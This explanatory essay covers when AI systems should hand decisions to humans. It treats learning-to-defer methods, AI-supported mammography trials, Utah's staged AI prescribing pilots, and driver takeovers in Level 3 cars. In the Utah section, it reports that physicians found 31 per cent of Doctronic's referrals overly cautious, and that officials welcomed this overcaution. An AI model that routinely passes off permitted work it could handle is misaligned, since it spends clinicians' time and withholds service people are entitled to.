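The chance of being right is an incomplete measure of capability because it leaves out the harm that errors do. Suppose a hospital considers a missed cancer fifty times as bad as an unnecessary recall for more tests. A model that is 97 per cent sure that a woman's scan is clear will usually be right to clear it, but the expected harm of clearing it is 0.03 × 50 = 1.5, while the expected harm of recalling her is 0.97. The hospital should therefore compare expected harms. The rule keeps the same form, so the model should pass a case on if the expected harm from the clinician's decision, plus the burden of asking, is lower than the expected harm from its own.

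### Why the model's uncertainty is not enough

A simpler policy is to pass the clinician every case the model is unsure about. It needs no estimate of how well the clinician would do, but it fails when the clinician finds the same scans hard. The table adds two invented scans to the two above.

| Scan | Model's chance of being right | Clinician's chance of being right | Gain from asking, after a cost of 0.05 |
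|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.85 | −0.12 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| D | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

A model that defers whenever its own chance of being right is below 0.80 hands B and C to the clinician. Handing over C helps little, because the clinician is nearly as likely as the model to get it wrong. The model keeps D because it is fairly confident, even though the clinician would almost certainly be right.

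Scans like C are common in women with interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, had radiologists re-examine the earlier scans of 119 such women in a Swiss programme. The radiologists found no abnormality in 82 of them, even in hindsight. AI does not reliably find these cancers either. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, an AI model marked the correct site in 16 of 46 interval cancers and the wrong place in 11. A different kind of test would probably help some of these women more than having another radiologist or an AI read the same scan.

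The mistake gets worse when clinicians have little time. If the radiologist can look at only one of the four scans, a model that selects scans by its own uncertainty will send C instead of B, and the hospital will lose 0.03 by asking. When more scans would benefit than the clinicians can read, the hospital should rank them by expected gain and work down the list until time runs out. This is equivalent to raising the cost of asking until the number of deferred scans matches the time available. At any cost between 0.09 and 0.15, only B passes the test. If some scans take much longer to read than others, the hospital should rank them by expected gain per minute.

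### How models learn to defer

In 1957 C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters, described a "reject" option that lets a machine decline to answer. He analysed it more fully in 1970. He assigned a penalty of 1 to every error and a fixed penalty d to every rejection. The best policy is then to reject whenever the machine's chance of being right is below 1 − d. If the clinician is wrong 15 per cent of the time and asking adds a penalty of 0.05, d is 0.20 and the threshold is 0.80. This policy went wrong on scans C and D because it uses the same d for every case, although the clinician is better at some cases than others.

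Madras, Pitassi and Zemel removed that assumption in *Predict Responsibly* (2018), the paper that established learning to defer as a subject. Their objective measures the loss of the whole system by adding the model's loss on the cases it decides to the person's loss, plus a penalty for deferring, on the cases it passes on. Training the model and the deferral rule together lets the model specialise. If radiologists are reliable on some type of scan, the model can be poor at reading those scans, which it defers, and improve on others. The experiments tested the method with simulated decision-makers, some of them deliberately biased, and did not show how real clinicians would fare.

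Counting errors is a poor way to train a neural network. Training makes small adjustments that reduce the loss, but a small adjustment usually changes no decisions, so the error count stays the same. Researchers therefore train on a smooth substitute called a surrogate loss. A surrogate is *consistent* if minimising it, given enough data and a flexible enough model, also minimises the loss that people care about.

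Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, found a consistent surrogate for deferral. They treat "defer" as one more label, beside "cancer" and "no cancer", and have the model spread a total probability of 1 over all the labels. For each training case the loss is

−log p(true label) − [1 if the clinician was right, otherwise 0] × log p(defer)

Training always rewards the model for putting probability on the true diagnosis, and also for putting some on "defer" if the clinician got that case right. After ideal training, each label's share is proportional to how often it is correct. For scan B, the best diagnosis gets 0.70/1.85 = 0.38 and "defer" gets 0.85/1.85 = 0.46, so the model defers. For scan A, the shares are 0.50 and 0.46, so the model makes the diagnosis itself. This version has no penalty for asking the clinician. *Realizable H-Consistent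 and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) uses a more general target, in which deferring carries a fixed penalty β, plus α if the expert is wrong. With α at 1 and β at 0.05, the best policy for that target is the rule derived above.

### Calibration

Every version of the rule depends on two estimates, and both can be wrong. A model is *calibrated* if it is right in 90 per cent of the cases to which it gives a 90 per cent chance of being right, and similarly at every other level. If an overconfident model reports 0.92 for scan A but is right in only 78 per cent of such cases, it keeps the scan even though passing it on would gain 0.02.

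The clinician's accuracy is harder to estimate. The estimate has to come from past decisions on similar cases whose true diagnosis was later established, and accuracy varies between radiologists and from day to day. Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate can also produce impossible estimates. It implies that the clinician's accuracy is p/(1 − p), where p is the probability the model assigns to "defer". When p is 0.46, this gives the correct accuracy of 85 per cent, but if imperfect training produces a p of 0.55, the implied accuracy is 122 per cent. In 2022, Verma and Nalisnick proposed a training objective that avoids impossible values and gives better-calibrated estimates.

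A hospital that has bought an approved model usually can't retrain it. Narasimhan and colleagues addressed this in 2022 with a method that learns only the deferral rule and leaves the model unchanged. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) calls this two-stage learning. The model can't specialise as it could with joint training, but the hospital can revise the deferral rule whenever its staff change.

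### Several clinicians, changing clinicians and queues

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 considers a group of clinicians instead of one. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits Verma and colleagues (2023) with first extending the one-stage surrogates to several experts. The natural extension gives each expert a separate "defer" label, but this damages the model. With one clinician who is right 85 per cent of the time, the diagnoses together receive 1/1.85, or 54 per cent, of the probability. With ten such clinicians, they receive 1/9.5, or about 11 per cent, which leaves a weak training signal for the diagnosis itself. In *When More Experts Hurt*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) prove that this kind of underfitting is inherent with several experts, and trace it to the difficulty of learning whom to trust. Their remedy picks one confident and correct expert for each case, which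 makes the problem resemble the one-expert version.

*Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* addresses data in which a few experts are the best choice for most cases, so the model hardly learns when to use the specialists. In a hospital, the same pattern would also overload the best radiologist. Training data for a group of experts are also expensive, because every expert ordinarily has to give an opinion on every case. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) reduces the number of opinions needed by choosing which experts to consult about each training example. This saves clinicians' time while the system is being built but doesn't reduce their workload afterwards. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses groups of experts that change over time.

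*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a language model that passes questions to a limited number of human experts. Alves and colleagues (2024) had limited each expert's workload, using error estimates made in advance. In the 2026 paper, cases arrive one after another, and whether a case is worth deferring depends partly on the queue. For example, a scan worth deferring at nine in the morning may not be worth deferring at noon if it would then delay twelve others. The system also has to learn from feedback that arrives late, and only on the cases it deferred.

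### Simulations on past cases

Google's CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) brought deferral to a wide medical audience in 2023. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues describe it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*. CoDoC works on top of an existing diagnostic model, without using the image itself. It learns from past cases, each with the model's score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis, in which score ranges the clinicians did better than the model. Its weakness is that it treats all scans with the same score alike, so it could not distinguish B from C if their scores were equal.

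On records from British breast screening, CoDoC produced 25 per cent fewer false positives than two readers with an arbitrator, without missing more cancers. It also cut the clinicians' workload by 66 per cent. For tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5 to 15 per cent with three of the five commercial models the researchers tested, so the gain evidently depends on the model it is paired with.

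The German study *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig and colleagues, 2022) shows that dividing scans between a model and radiologists can improve screening even when the model alone is less accurate than the average radiologist. In a simulation, the model decided the scans for which its confidence was highest, 63 per cent of one dataset, and radiologists read the rest. Sensitivity, the share of cancers found, rose by 2.6 percentage points over radiologists alone, and specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, rose by 1.0.

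Both results come from retrospective simulations, which share two weaknesses, and only a trial can avoid both. First, the simulations reuse decisions that radiologists made while reading every scan. Once a model has removed the easy scans, a much higher proportion of the rest show cancer, and radiologists may read them differently. Second, the records are incomplete, because a woman whom the radiologists cleared but the model would have recalled had no biopsy at the time. Her true diagnosis is known only if a cancer appeared later.

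### The Swedish mammography trial

The largest such trial is MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to either standard reading by two radiologists or reading with AI support. The AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The radiologists also saw the AI's findings.

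At least one radiologist read every scan, so the AI never diagnosed anyone by itself. It controlled only whether a scan got a second human reader. It based that choice on its estimate of the cancer risk, without estimating what the second reader would add.

An interim safety analysis of the trial's first 80,033 women, summarised in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. The difference just missed statistical significance. False positives were 1.5 per cent in both groups. The later analysis of detection, reported in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Radiologists had 44 per cent less reading work with AI.

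Finding more cancers at screening is a good sign but does not prove benefit, since some of the extra cancers might never have caused trouble. The trial's primary outcome was therefore interval cancers, which screening had missed or which grew quickly afterwards. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the interval cancer results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

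| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers at stage T2 or above (generally over 2 cm) | 38 | 48 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12 per cent lower with AI, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the difference as a reduction that the AI achieved, which is more than the trial can support. The researchers set out to test whether the rate with AI was at most 20 per cent higher, and the interval's upper limit of 18 per cent is just within that margin. There were also fewer invasive and larger cancers with AI, but Gommers and colleagues report these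 results only descriptively.

The gain in sensitivity is statistically significant, and nearly all of it comes from extra detections at screening. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. From the published rates, the AI group had about 75 more cancers found at screening and about 11 fewer interval cancers, in groups of almost equal size. Some of the extra cancers would otherwise have been found at the next screening, and finding them sooner is a benefit if earlier treatment helps. Others may never have caused harm. Two years of follow-up isn't enough to distinguish between these cases.

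The practical result is still strong for hospitals short of radiologists, because AI support did about as well as a second reader or better, with little more than half the reading. But it applies to the version of the AI used in the trial, version 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a retrospective Norwegian study, compared that version with the later version 2.1. Version 1.7 gave its top score of 10 to 87.1 per cent of the cancers found at screening and version 2.1 to 93.5 per cent, while both gave it to about 45 per cent of interval cancers. Although this looks like an improvement, the same rule, "two readers for a score of 10", now selects a different set of scans, so a hospital that updates its software should check the rule again.

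### Reading with AI or dividing the cases

MASAI used the AI both to sort the scans and to advise the radiologists reading them, so its results can't separate the two effects. The alternative is to split the cases, with the AI deciding some alone and radiologists deciding the rest without seeing its opinion. Experiments give reasons to doubt that a radiologist with AI advice does better than either the radiologist or the AI alone.

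In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. The predictions did not reliably improve their diagnoses. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own reading, and treated the two as independent evidence even though both came largely from the same image. The paper concludes that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist assisted by AI.

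People can also give the advice too much weight. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was correct, about 80 per cent of the ratings were correct at every level of experience. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to about 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and 45 per cent among the very experienced. The experiment probably exaggerates the effect, because nobody's health depended on the answer and 12 of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

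A third arrangement keeps the AI's and radiologists' opinions separate for longer. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a prospective study in which the AI read each scan independently of two radiologists, who could not see its result. Any scan above a set score went to a conference of radiologists, even if neither reader had flagged it. Separate readings can catch more cancers. For example, if the AI and a radiologist each miss 20 per cent of cancers, both will miss only 4 per cent if their misses are independent, but 20 per cent if the radiologist simply follows the AI. Both radiologists still read every scan, so the arrangement does not save them time.

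The experiments with assisted readers are compatible with the MASAI results. MASAI compared one assisted radiologist, or two for the riskiest scans, with two unassisted ones, and the assisted readers did well. It had no group in which the AI cleared low-scoring scans alone, so it does not show whether the one radiologist who read those scans added much. The simulations suggest that dividing the scans between the AI and radiologists could save more work, but a health service would want a trial before it let the AI clear women whose scans no person had looked at.

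### Authorisation in stages: the Utah pilots

The law may not allow a model to decide a case even when it is good enough to do so. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend specific state rules for one product for a limited time if the agency that regulates the field agrees. It has used this power to let AI systems prescribe medicine, with less physician control as a system builds a track record.

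Nolla Health's acne pilot began in autumn 2026. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), adults can get creams and other topical treatments without an office visit. The system chooses only from preapproved treatments, and the pilot excludes severe acne and oral medicines. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out. The AI then issues prescriptions by itself, and a physician reviews each day's decisions afterwards. This stage lasts until the 500th patient, according to Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), although ASCO AI in Oncology describes it as a stage of 500 patients. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

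The physician decides, with advice from the AI, until the first stage ends. Control then passes to the AI, and the physician can only correct its decisions after they have taken effect. This is tolerable for an acne cream, because a patient who has used the wrong one for a day can usually just stop. It would be a poor arrangement for a drug that causes harm with the first dose.

Utah's earlier pilot has higher stakes. Since January 2026, a system from Doctronic has handled prescription renewals for 191 common drugs. The drugs listed in the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) range from vitamin D to blood thinners and a drug for irregular heartbeat. The agreement requires physicians to review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes out, then every decision for the next 1,000 patients after it is made, and then 5 to 10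 per cent of decisions each month. The AI must pass a case to a physician if it falls outside clinical guidelines or the information conflicts, and patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

If a fraction e of decisions are wrong, the chance that n such reviews find no error is (1 − e)ⁿ. This chance is 5 per cent when e is about 3/n, so if n reviews find no error, an error rate as high as about 3/n is still reasonably possible. The table assumes one decision per patient and a reviewer who catches every error.

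| Decisions reviewed | Highest error rate consistent with finding none | Chance of finding an error if 1 in 100 is wrong | Chance of finding an error if 1 in 1,000 is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (acne, before issue) | 3.0% | 63% | 10% |
| 250 (renewals, before issue) | 1.2% | 92% | 22% |
| 500 (acne, through the second stage) | 0.6% | 99% | 39% |
| 1,250 (renewals, through the second stage) | 0.24% | over 99% | 71% |

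A hundred acne prescriptions reviewed without an error therefore rule out only an error rate above about 3 per cent. Showing with the same confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 decisions are wrong would take about 3,000 reviews without an error. If reviewers catch only half the errors, these limits double. Pooling the drugs can also hide errors. The 1,250 patients average between six and seven for each of the 191 drugs, so a mistake specific to one uncommon drug could easily never appear.

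Later sampling is even weaker. If a physician checks 20 prescriptions a week and 1 in 1,000 is wrong, the physician will find the first error after about 50 weeks on average, which is nearly the full length of the one-year acne pilot. A sample of 5 to 10 per cent can show that the system has become much worse, but it misses at least nine in ten errors, so it protects few of the patients who get a wrong prescription.

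Doctronic's early results show how hard it is to say what counts as an error. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and passed the other 28 per cent to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest, which went to a second physician. After both reviews, at least one physician had found the renewal appropriate in 97 per cent of cases. The second review could only raise the approval rate, because it left out the renewals that the first physician had accepted. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has started an independent evaluation.

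Physicians judged 31 per cent of the AI's referrals overly cautious, or about 9 in every 100 requests. The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. In terms of the deferral rule, the office is treating referrals as a small burden for now and expects to give that burden more weight later. That is sensible while the AI's accuracy is uncertain, since an unnecessary referral takes a few minutes of a physician's time and a wrong renewal can seriously harm a patient.

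The parties have been slower to agree on who may authorise these systems. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the renewal pilot, which they had learned about only after it started. The board's role is advisory, and the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) rejected the request on the grounds that a physician was still approving every renewal. A state can also waive only its own rules, and Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether the acne system is a medical device that needs federal approval. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in the renewal pilot.

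The state's reply to the board says that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before it moves to the next stage. The agreement lists the measures, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no threshold for them. Setting a threshold in advance would make the decision to loosen control much easier to check. A threshold for serious errors alone would be especially useful, since most disagreements so far have been about mild risks.

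TechTarget describes a commentary in which Michelle Mello of Stanford warns of "scope creep", where a company makes large changes to an accepted system without the scrutiny the system first received. Doctronic left injectable drugs off its first list for safety and hopes to add some once the system has a proven record. A clean record on tablets would be weak evidence about injections, so renewals of the new drugs should start at the first stage, with a physician approving each one.

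## Cars that ask the driver to take over

When a car can no longer drive itself on a motorway, the driver may have ten seconds to take over, whereas a physician who receives a referral from a prescribing system can take a few minutes to read it. The driver is present and normally has the skill and the right to drive, but she may not be ready if she has spent the last half hour reading.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, divides driving automation into six levels.

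| Level | What the car does | Who watches the road | Who copes when the car reaches its limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or intervenes briefly | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Driver | Driver, at once |
| 3 | Drives, on some roads and in some conditions | Car | Driver, when asked |
| 4 | Drives, on some roads and in some conditions | Car | Car |
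| 5 | Drives everywhere | Car | Car |

Level 3, or *conditional automation*, is the only level at which the driver may look away from the road but must take over on request. A Level 2 car can seem just as capable for an hour at a time, but its driver has to keep watching because the car may give almost no warning. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) describes road tests in which two Level 2 cars warned their drivers only about half a second before leaving the lane.

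### What UN Regulation 157 requires

Carmakers in Europe and many other countries get Level 3 cars approved under the UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 157*. The regulation took effect in January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties. It covers systems that drive on motorway-type roads, at first only up to 60 km/h. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), the next version raised the limit to 130 km/h and added provisions for changing lanes. That version has been in force since January 2023.

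The car must check throughout the journey that the driver could take over. If she leaves her seat for more than a second or unbuckles her belt, the car must issue a takeover request, which the regulation calls a transition demand. It must also look for signs that she is awake, such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls. It must treat her as unavailable unless she has met "at least two availability criteria" in the last 30 seconds. If she hasn't, the car warns her, and if she doesn't react suitably within 15 seconds, it issues the request.

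The request begins with a visual signal and a sound or vibration. As UNECE explains in an earlier version of the text, the car's own displays must then stop showing any film or game, although the car cannot control the driver's phone. Within four seconds the warning must intensify and include a "constant or intermittent haptic warning", such as a vibrating seat. The car keeps driving throughout, though it may slow down.

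If she still doesn't respond, the car begins its fallback, the minimal risk manoeuvre. It may do so "earliest 10 s after the start of the transition demand", or sooner if something serious has broken. It slows down, normally braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared, and stops with its hazard lights on unless she takes over on the way. At 130 km/h, the car covers about 360 metres in the ten seconds and another 160 metres while braking. (In the notation used for Friday, this strategy is H(10)A, where the agent's only decision is to stop.)

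When the car asks the driver to take over, she can switch the system off deliberately or override it with a firm enough input at the controls. Otherwise the car gives up control only when she is holding the wheel and it has confirmed that she is attentive, for example because she is "primarily looking at the road ahead" or checking her mirrors. Flemisch and colleagues recommend this kind of check, but it cannot confirm what she has understood.

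Two other clauses affect how to interpret the takeover experiments. If automated driving will have to end at a known point, such as a motorway exit, the car must request a takeover early enough to stop before that point if nobody responds. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake or swerve without waiting for the driver.

Even with these checks, a car travelling at 130 km/h can cover about two kilometres with nobody able to take over. If the driver falls asleep, 30 seconds may pass before the car has to treat her as unavailable, followed by 15 seconds of warning and a 10-second request to take over. The delay is harmless as long as the car can handle whatever it meets in that distance.

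### How long drivers take

*Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) studied 26 drivers in a simulator at the University of Southampton. The drivers either monitored an automated car or read a newspaper, and from time to time the car asked them to take over, with no hazard ahead. They were aged 20 to 52 and travelled at a simulated 70 mph, according to Eureka's *takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control, and their responses were slower and more variable when they had been reading.

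Most experiments put drivers in more urgent situations and find shorter takeover times. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times, mostly means, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same study to estimate how much various circumstances affect takeover time.

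| Circumstance | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| A longer time limit | +1.35 s |
| A handheld device in use | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s |
| Audible warning instead of visual only | −1.41 s |

Of the factors that affect takeover time, the time limit itself causes the most difficulty for anyone trying to set one. Drivers who are given longer take longer, partly because they use the time to check their mirrors or adjust their seat. A 15-second takeover in a calm experiment therefore doesn't show that the driver needed 15 seconds, and a very quick one may just mean that the driver was alarmed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a low average takeover time shouldn't necessarily be a design target, and they would prefer better sensors that give drivers more time.

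Ordinary drivers will probably take longer to respond than the published times suggest, because most of the studies tested the same participants several times. This gave them practice, and people who expect a request respond about half a second sooner. A commuter might go for weeks without one. Nearly all the studies also took place in simulators, where a slow response can't injure anyone. The effect of traffic is less certain than the table suggests, because *systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, a newer analysis of 51 studies, associates heavier traffic with shorter times.

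### Why the average says little about the slowest drivers

A car that gives every driver ten seconds to take over is safe from slow responses only if hardly any drivers take longer, or if it can stop safely for those who do. The average response time doesn't show how many will take longer. The table uses an invented example in which drivers take four seconds on average. It assumes a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, as researchers usually observe.

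| Standard deviation | Drivers who take over 10 s | Time needed to cover 99% | Time needed to cover 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 1 in 17,000 | 6.9 s | 8.3 s |
| 2 s | 1 in 68 | 10.7 s | 15.4 s |
| 4 s | 1 in 15 | 19.6 s | 37.1 s |

All three groups have the same average takeover time, yet the last needs more than four times as long as the first for 999 in 1,000 drivers to take over. The average is still informative, since Zhang and colleagues found that groups with higher means also tend to vary more. But they stress that outliers determine the risk of a collision, and they decline to recommend a safe time limit from their data. The data may also omit the worst outliers, because a participant who never responds has no takeover time to include in the average.

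Experiments are also too small to reveal rare failures. In one described below, 57 drivers each took over nine times and nobody crashed. Even if repeated takeovers by one person are treated as independent, the calculation used for the Utah prescriptions shows that drivers could still crash in up to about 0.6 per cent of takeovers, a rate that would be intolerable on a public road.

A much longer limit would give more drivers enough time to take over, but they may mistake a request that comes long before any visible problem for a false alarm and ignore it. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles and found suggested limits of 5 to 15 seconds. One study in the review found that older people preferred 45 seconds to 15, so a single limit may not suit all drivers.

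### Taking the wheel and understanding the road

The simplest measure of a takeover is how soon the driver touches the wheel or presses a button. A stricter measure is how soon she makes a deliberate input, which researchers often define as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10 per cent of the way. Neither measure shows whether the driver knows what is around her. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders*, describe a longer sequence in which the driver notices the request, works out what it means, looks at the road, chooses an action, carries it out and steadies the car. A driver can notice and understand the request quickly but still have trouble carrying out the action and steadying the car.

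*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) analysed 466 takeovers by 57 drivers in an experiment at Delft University of Technology, using questionnaires, eye tracking and driving data. The drivers did a memory task while the car drove at 100 km/h. They were asked to take over seven seconds before the car would reach a crash ahead, which they then had to steer around in light or heavier traffic. Drivers who were more aware of the situation responded sooner, especially with reflexive actions. The quality of their driving depended more on spare capacity, which is the driver's ability minus the demands of the task. A warning that gets hands onto the wheel faster may therefore do little to improve the steering that follows.

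*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a second paper with the same set-up, examines how much time remained once the driver had taken control. The best results came with five to six seconds left. The paper proposes predicting each driver's takeover time and adding a margin of 6.35 seconds for drivers who need up to three seconds and 5.30 seconds for slower drivers.

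The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. Everyone had seven seconds, so the people with five or six left were the ones who responded within one or two. The comparison shows that quick drivers did better than slow ones, but not that slow drivers would do better with more time. It also can't show that the benefit levels off at six seconds, because hardly anyone could have had more left. The proposed formula also gives 9.35 seconds to a driver who needs 3.0 but only 8.40 to one who needs 3.1. Fitting the limit to the driver is still a sensible idea, but it needs a trial in which the limit varies.

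On real roads, danger can last after the driver takes control. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected recordings from 364 drivers of cars with Level 2 systems. They examined 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing on the vehicle in front when the system switched off. In 78.5 per cent of them, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the system switched off than at any point in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the time to collision reached its lowest point an average of about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

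Part of this result follows from how the cases were selected, since a car closing on another will keep getting nearer until the braking takes effect. These drivers were also supposed to be watching the road, and most of those who braked or steered had begun before the system switched off. A driver who has been reading would presumably need longer. The finding is a good reason for a car to keep its emergency braking ready for several seconds after handing over control.

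How quickly drivers take over is an even poorer guide to how well they can drive when they have just woken up. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025) studied 24 people who were short of sleep and napped in a simulator until the car woke them. They had 30 seconds to take over on a straight, empty road. Those who woke from deeper sleep made more errors, although they weren't significantly slower to take over than when they had stayed awake. Tomzig and colleagues recommend against waking people from deeper sleep to drive, and say that anyone woken this way should have time to recover first. Aviation guidelines recommend that pilots wait 15 to 20 minutes between a nap and a return to duty, which is longer than any car could wait for a driver to take over.

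### Air France 447

Airline pilots are trained, and they are supposed to be monitoring the aircraft when the autopilot hands over. Even so, one crew lost an aircraft that could still fly, according to the final report (2012) by the BEA, the French accident investigators. On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet. The captain had gone to rest and left two co-pilots at the controls. Ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes, the readings stopped agreeing, and the autopilot disconnected. About a second later, one co-pilot announced that he had the controls.

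The pilot took over very quickly by the standards of the driving experiments. He then pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet and lost speed until it stalled: air no longer flowed smoothly enough over its wings to hold it up. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. The BEA concluded that the crew never understood that they had stalled. The aircraft hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

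The autopilot disconnected because the speed readings had failed, so the pilots took over just as they lost the information they most needed to fly the plane. The same failure switched off the protection that normally keeps an A330 from stalling. The readings returned within about a minute, but by then the situation was far worse and harder to recognise. The stall warning also became misleading. At very low measured speeds, the system treated the data as invalid and silenced the warning, which then started again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose.

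Neither co-pilot had practised flying manually or dealing with unreliable airspeed readings at high altitude. They also lost track of who was flying. The second co-pilot took over, and the first took control back almost at once without saying so, even though pilots are meant to use a spoken exchange to prevent this confusion.

Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in similar aircraft and flown on safely, so an average over those flights would have made the handover look reliable. Handovers in cars are likely to have the same problem, because the conditions a car's sensors can't handle, such as heavy rain or missing lane markings, also make the road harder for a person to read. But a car can stop on the road, which an aircraft at 35,000 feet can't do.

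### Shared steering

Some engineers would avoid the sudden switch by letting driver and car steer together. In the simplest version, which the 2020 review of shared control by Wang and colleagues describes, the steering that reaches the wheels is

u = λ × (driver's input) + (1 − λ) × (car's input)

The weight λ runs from 0, where the car has full control, to 1, where the driver has it. If the driver's steering input is 10 degrees, the car's is 2 degrees, and λ is 0.25, the wheels turn 4 degrees. During a handover, the car can raise λ gradually as the driver's steering becomes steadier, so her first clumsy movement has little effect.

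In another design, the driver and the car both apply force to the same steering wheel, so the driver can feel how the car is steering and push against it. Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which this kind of continuous feedback worked better than switching between driving manually and supervising the car, and others in which it reduced the driver's workload.

A weighted average of the driver's and the car's steering can be worse than either input. If the driver steers 10 degrees left around an obstacle and the car steers 10 degrees right, equal weights send them straight into it. The design needs a rule for disagreements, and that rule again gives one of them control. Shared steering also works only while the driver has her hands on the wheel, so it can smooth the last seconds of a Level 3 handover but can't shorten the time she takes to put down her phone.

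### Whether to keep the handover

Several companies decided that the handover was too dangerous to sell. Google tested a motorway system on its own employees in 2013 and filmed some of them napping or putting on make-up at speed. John Krafcik, then head of its successor Waymo, said in 2017 that these drivers had lost track of what was happening around them and found it hard to take over. The company abandoned the system and worked on cars that need no driver. Ford also planned to skip Level 3, after its engineers dozed off in test cars they were supposed to be supervising.

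These are good reasons to distrust a handover at short notice. But the people in those tests were meant to be watching the road, as Level 2 requires. A carmaker that skips Level 3 and sells Level 2 in the meantime still depends on a bored driver, and gives her much less warning than Level 3 would.

Supporters of Level 3 can point out that a car approved under Regulation 157 never has to rely on a quick response from the driver. It gives the driver at least ten seconds to take over except after a serious fault, deals with imminent collisions itself, and stops if nobody takes over. On this view, much of the laboratory evidence concerns a situation that shouldn't arise, because a car that can detect a wreck seven seconds ahead can brake for it. De Winter, Stanton and Eisma (2021) also question the standard experiment in *Is the take-over paradigm a mere convenience?*, and their objection carries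 some weight because two of them had helped to establish that experiment.

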